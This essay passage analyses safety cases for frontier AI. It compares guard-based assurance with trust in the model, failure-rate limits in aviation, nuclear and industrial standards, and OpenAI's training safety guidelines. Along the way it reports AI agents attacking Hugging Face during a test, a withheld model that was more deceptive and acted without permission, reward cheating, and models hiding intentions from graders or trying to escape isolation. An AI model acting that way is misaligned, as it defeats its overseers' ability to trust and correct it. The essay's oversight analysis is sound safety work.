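The rival position starts from that admission and holds that if no guard covers everything a general-purpose model might do, somebody must show that the model itself is trustworthy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) comes close to this view, proposing that companies developing the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It allows for guards, since it counts adding safeguards as part of development, but it puts the burden of explanation on the model's developer and leaves out companies that build products on the model.

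In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers assuring a critical system first describe its surroundings, state what it should do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. Only then do they specify, build and verify the system. Opaque learned components make it difficult to specify and verify. When nobody knows what a model will be used for, all the earlier steps are difficult too, and a guard depends on them because they determine what it should block. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can also run it without a guard.

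The number of users also matters, because a fault in a widely used model may affect thousands of products at once, while a fault in one company's payment system affects that company. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a general-purpose model should perhaps be more highly assured than any single application, though this seems harder.

Some harm also happens before there is any application to regulate. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, and no customer was using them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and that alignment matters more as a model gets wider access. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat the worst threats from AI as remote and a distraction, because they consider current technology far from real intelligence. No person ordered the Hugging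 Face attack, which makes that judgment look weaker.

In response to the rival position, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence does not become available just because it is needed. Tests cannot establish very low failure rates for a learned model, and interpretability so far explains only fragments of its behavior. Developers often try to make up for the missing evidence by training a model to follow written principles, with another model judging how well it does. Bloomfield and Rushby find the results surprisingly good but say the method smacks of "the fox guarding the henhouse".

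Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a distinction between two kinds of trust from the security writer Bruce Schneier. People trust a friend to mail a letter because they know the friend's character, and they trust the postal service because rules, managers and laws constrain it. A chatbot's fluency encourages people to trust it as they would a friend, but nobody can predict when the training that makes it polite will stop working. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust AI only as people trust well-engineered technology, with an explicit contract that something outside the model enforces.

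They could also point out that the barrier around OpenAI's agents was ordinary software, not a small verified guard, so its failure is little evidence against verified guards. This reply helps less than it seems to, because nobody has built a verified guard that would let such agents do the same work.

Supporters of trustworthy models might answer that evidence can accumulate in use, as it does for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called *bootstrapping*. Suppose an aircraft system needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its fleet's lifetime. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence about 10⁵ hours is enough. If engineers already have good reason to think the system contains no faults, 10⁴ hours of testing without a failure can provide that confidence. The first year's flights then support a claim about the second year, when more aircraft are flying. A developer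 might likewise release a model to a few users first, then gradually to more.

The method depends on the engineers' prior confidence, which developers of large language models cannot yet justify. Each new model also starts without a record of its own, and its first users face the highest risk. A gradual release is still wise because it limits how many people a fault can hurt before somebody notices it.

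Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument when the harm can be stated exactly, because a proof about a guard does not get weaker as the model behind it gets more capable. Otherwise, the safety case has to rest on the model itself. If the tests resemble real use, the available evidence might support a claim of one failure in a thousand, and an honest developer will have to keep the model out of jobs that require greater reliability.

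### What the standards ask for

Most standards for safety-critical equipment predate large learned models. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels. For functions that operate continuously, level 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. A 2024 companion document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

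Airliner rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the failure rate can therefore be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the aircraft of a modern type make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights lasting about 90 minutes on average.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA asks for *learning assurance*, documented evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on data it was not trained on. The limits for the whole aircraft still apply. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for AI in aviation.

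A good process does not by itself give a failure probability, and learned components lack the track record that makes up for this in conventional aircraft software.

Other standards rely more on checks during use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, a guideline for unmanned aircraft that endorses guards, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires extensive *safety performance indicators*. These measurements test the smaller claims in a safety case while the system is running. If one claim is that a car always stays at least a meter from pedestrians, the car can record every time it comes closer. Developers who saw frequent violations would know that the case was wrong, perhaps before anyone got hurt.

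### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

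The guidelines cover three technical subjects:

- *Alignment training.* Developers look for flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to keep bad intentions out of it.
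- *Containment.* Developers attack their own test environments to find gaps, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* A system watches for misaligned actions and alerts a person on call. If nobody responds in time, the training run pauses automatically.

OpenAI's management rules resemble those of other hazardous industries. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that invalidates the case, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, it must publish its findings.

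An automatic pause when nobody answers an alert is a good rule because it makes the safe outcome the default. Nearly everything else in the list rests on tests or judgment. OpenAI's November account comes closest to a physical barrier. It says frontier training should take place without live internet access and describes network perimeters that isolate the whole computing cluster. An agent with no connection cannot attack a distant company, however capable it is. OpenAI then checks the isolation by having its strongest models try to escape, which can find gaps but cannot show that none remain. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although the November account also describes safety reviews at each later stage. OpenAI acknowledges in the November account that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

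In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but finds that it falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
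2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims read like the middle of a safety case for a learned model. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Detection is the weakest step, and developers can test it only on subversion they know about or have provoked. The claim about training incentives is the closest to an analysis of the design, because it concerns how the model came to behave as it does. But a training process with no visible incentive for subversion does not prove that the resulting model is free of it.

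Zvi considers OpenAI's guidelines a large improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is uneasy about safety cases that rely on listing risks, as Sandia's engineers were about lists of accidents. He would also count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, since the attempt is evidence about the model either way.

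The reviews can block a model's release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. That decision required only evidence that the model was worse, which is much easier to obtain than evidence that a model is safe enough.

### Which claims have a number

The claims differ in strength and also in what the numbers count:

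| Source of the limit | What must stay rare | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons order | premature detonation in normal environments | 10⁻⁹ per weapon lifetime |
| US nuclear weapons order | premature detonation in abnormal environments | 10⁻⁶ per accident or exposure |
| Rules for airliners | catastrophic failure | about 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | dangerous failure of a continuous safety function | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
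| IEC 61508, level 1 | dangerous failure of a continuous safety function | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | severe misaligned behavior | no probability in the accounts by 卜, The Indian Express and Zvi |

The nuclear and aviation limits are both 10⁻⁹, but the nuclear limit covers a weapon's whole lifetime and the aviation limit covers one hour. If a weapon lasts 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, its limit for normal environments is roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, about 260,000 times stricter than an airliner's. Weapon designers can argue for such a figure because a stored weapon has almost nothing to do, whereas an airliner has to keep working for its passengers to survive and an AI agent has to keep acting to be useful.

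Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale on which 10⁻³ is weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ is modest and 10⁻⁹ is strong. They place the lower levels of the industrial and aviation standards in the weak to modest range. They would ask for something like 10⁻¹² for threats to humanity's existence. They call these allocations speculative, because nobody has yet analyzed the risks of AI applications well enough to place them on the scale.

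A limit also depends on what the public will accept. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and a former head of Volkswagen said that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Walske chose the numerical limits for nuclear weapons in 1968, but nobody has done so for frontier AI.

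InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common limits on the capabilities of AI systems, and wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds a limit. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. A regulator could use perplexity to decide when to ask for a safety case, but not to estimate how likely a model is to do harm.
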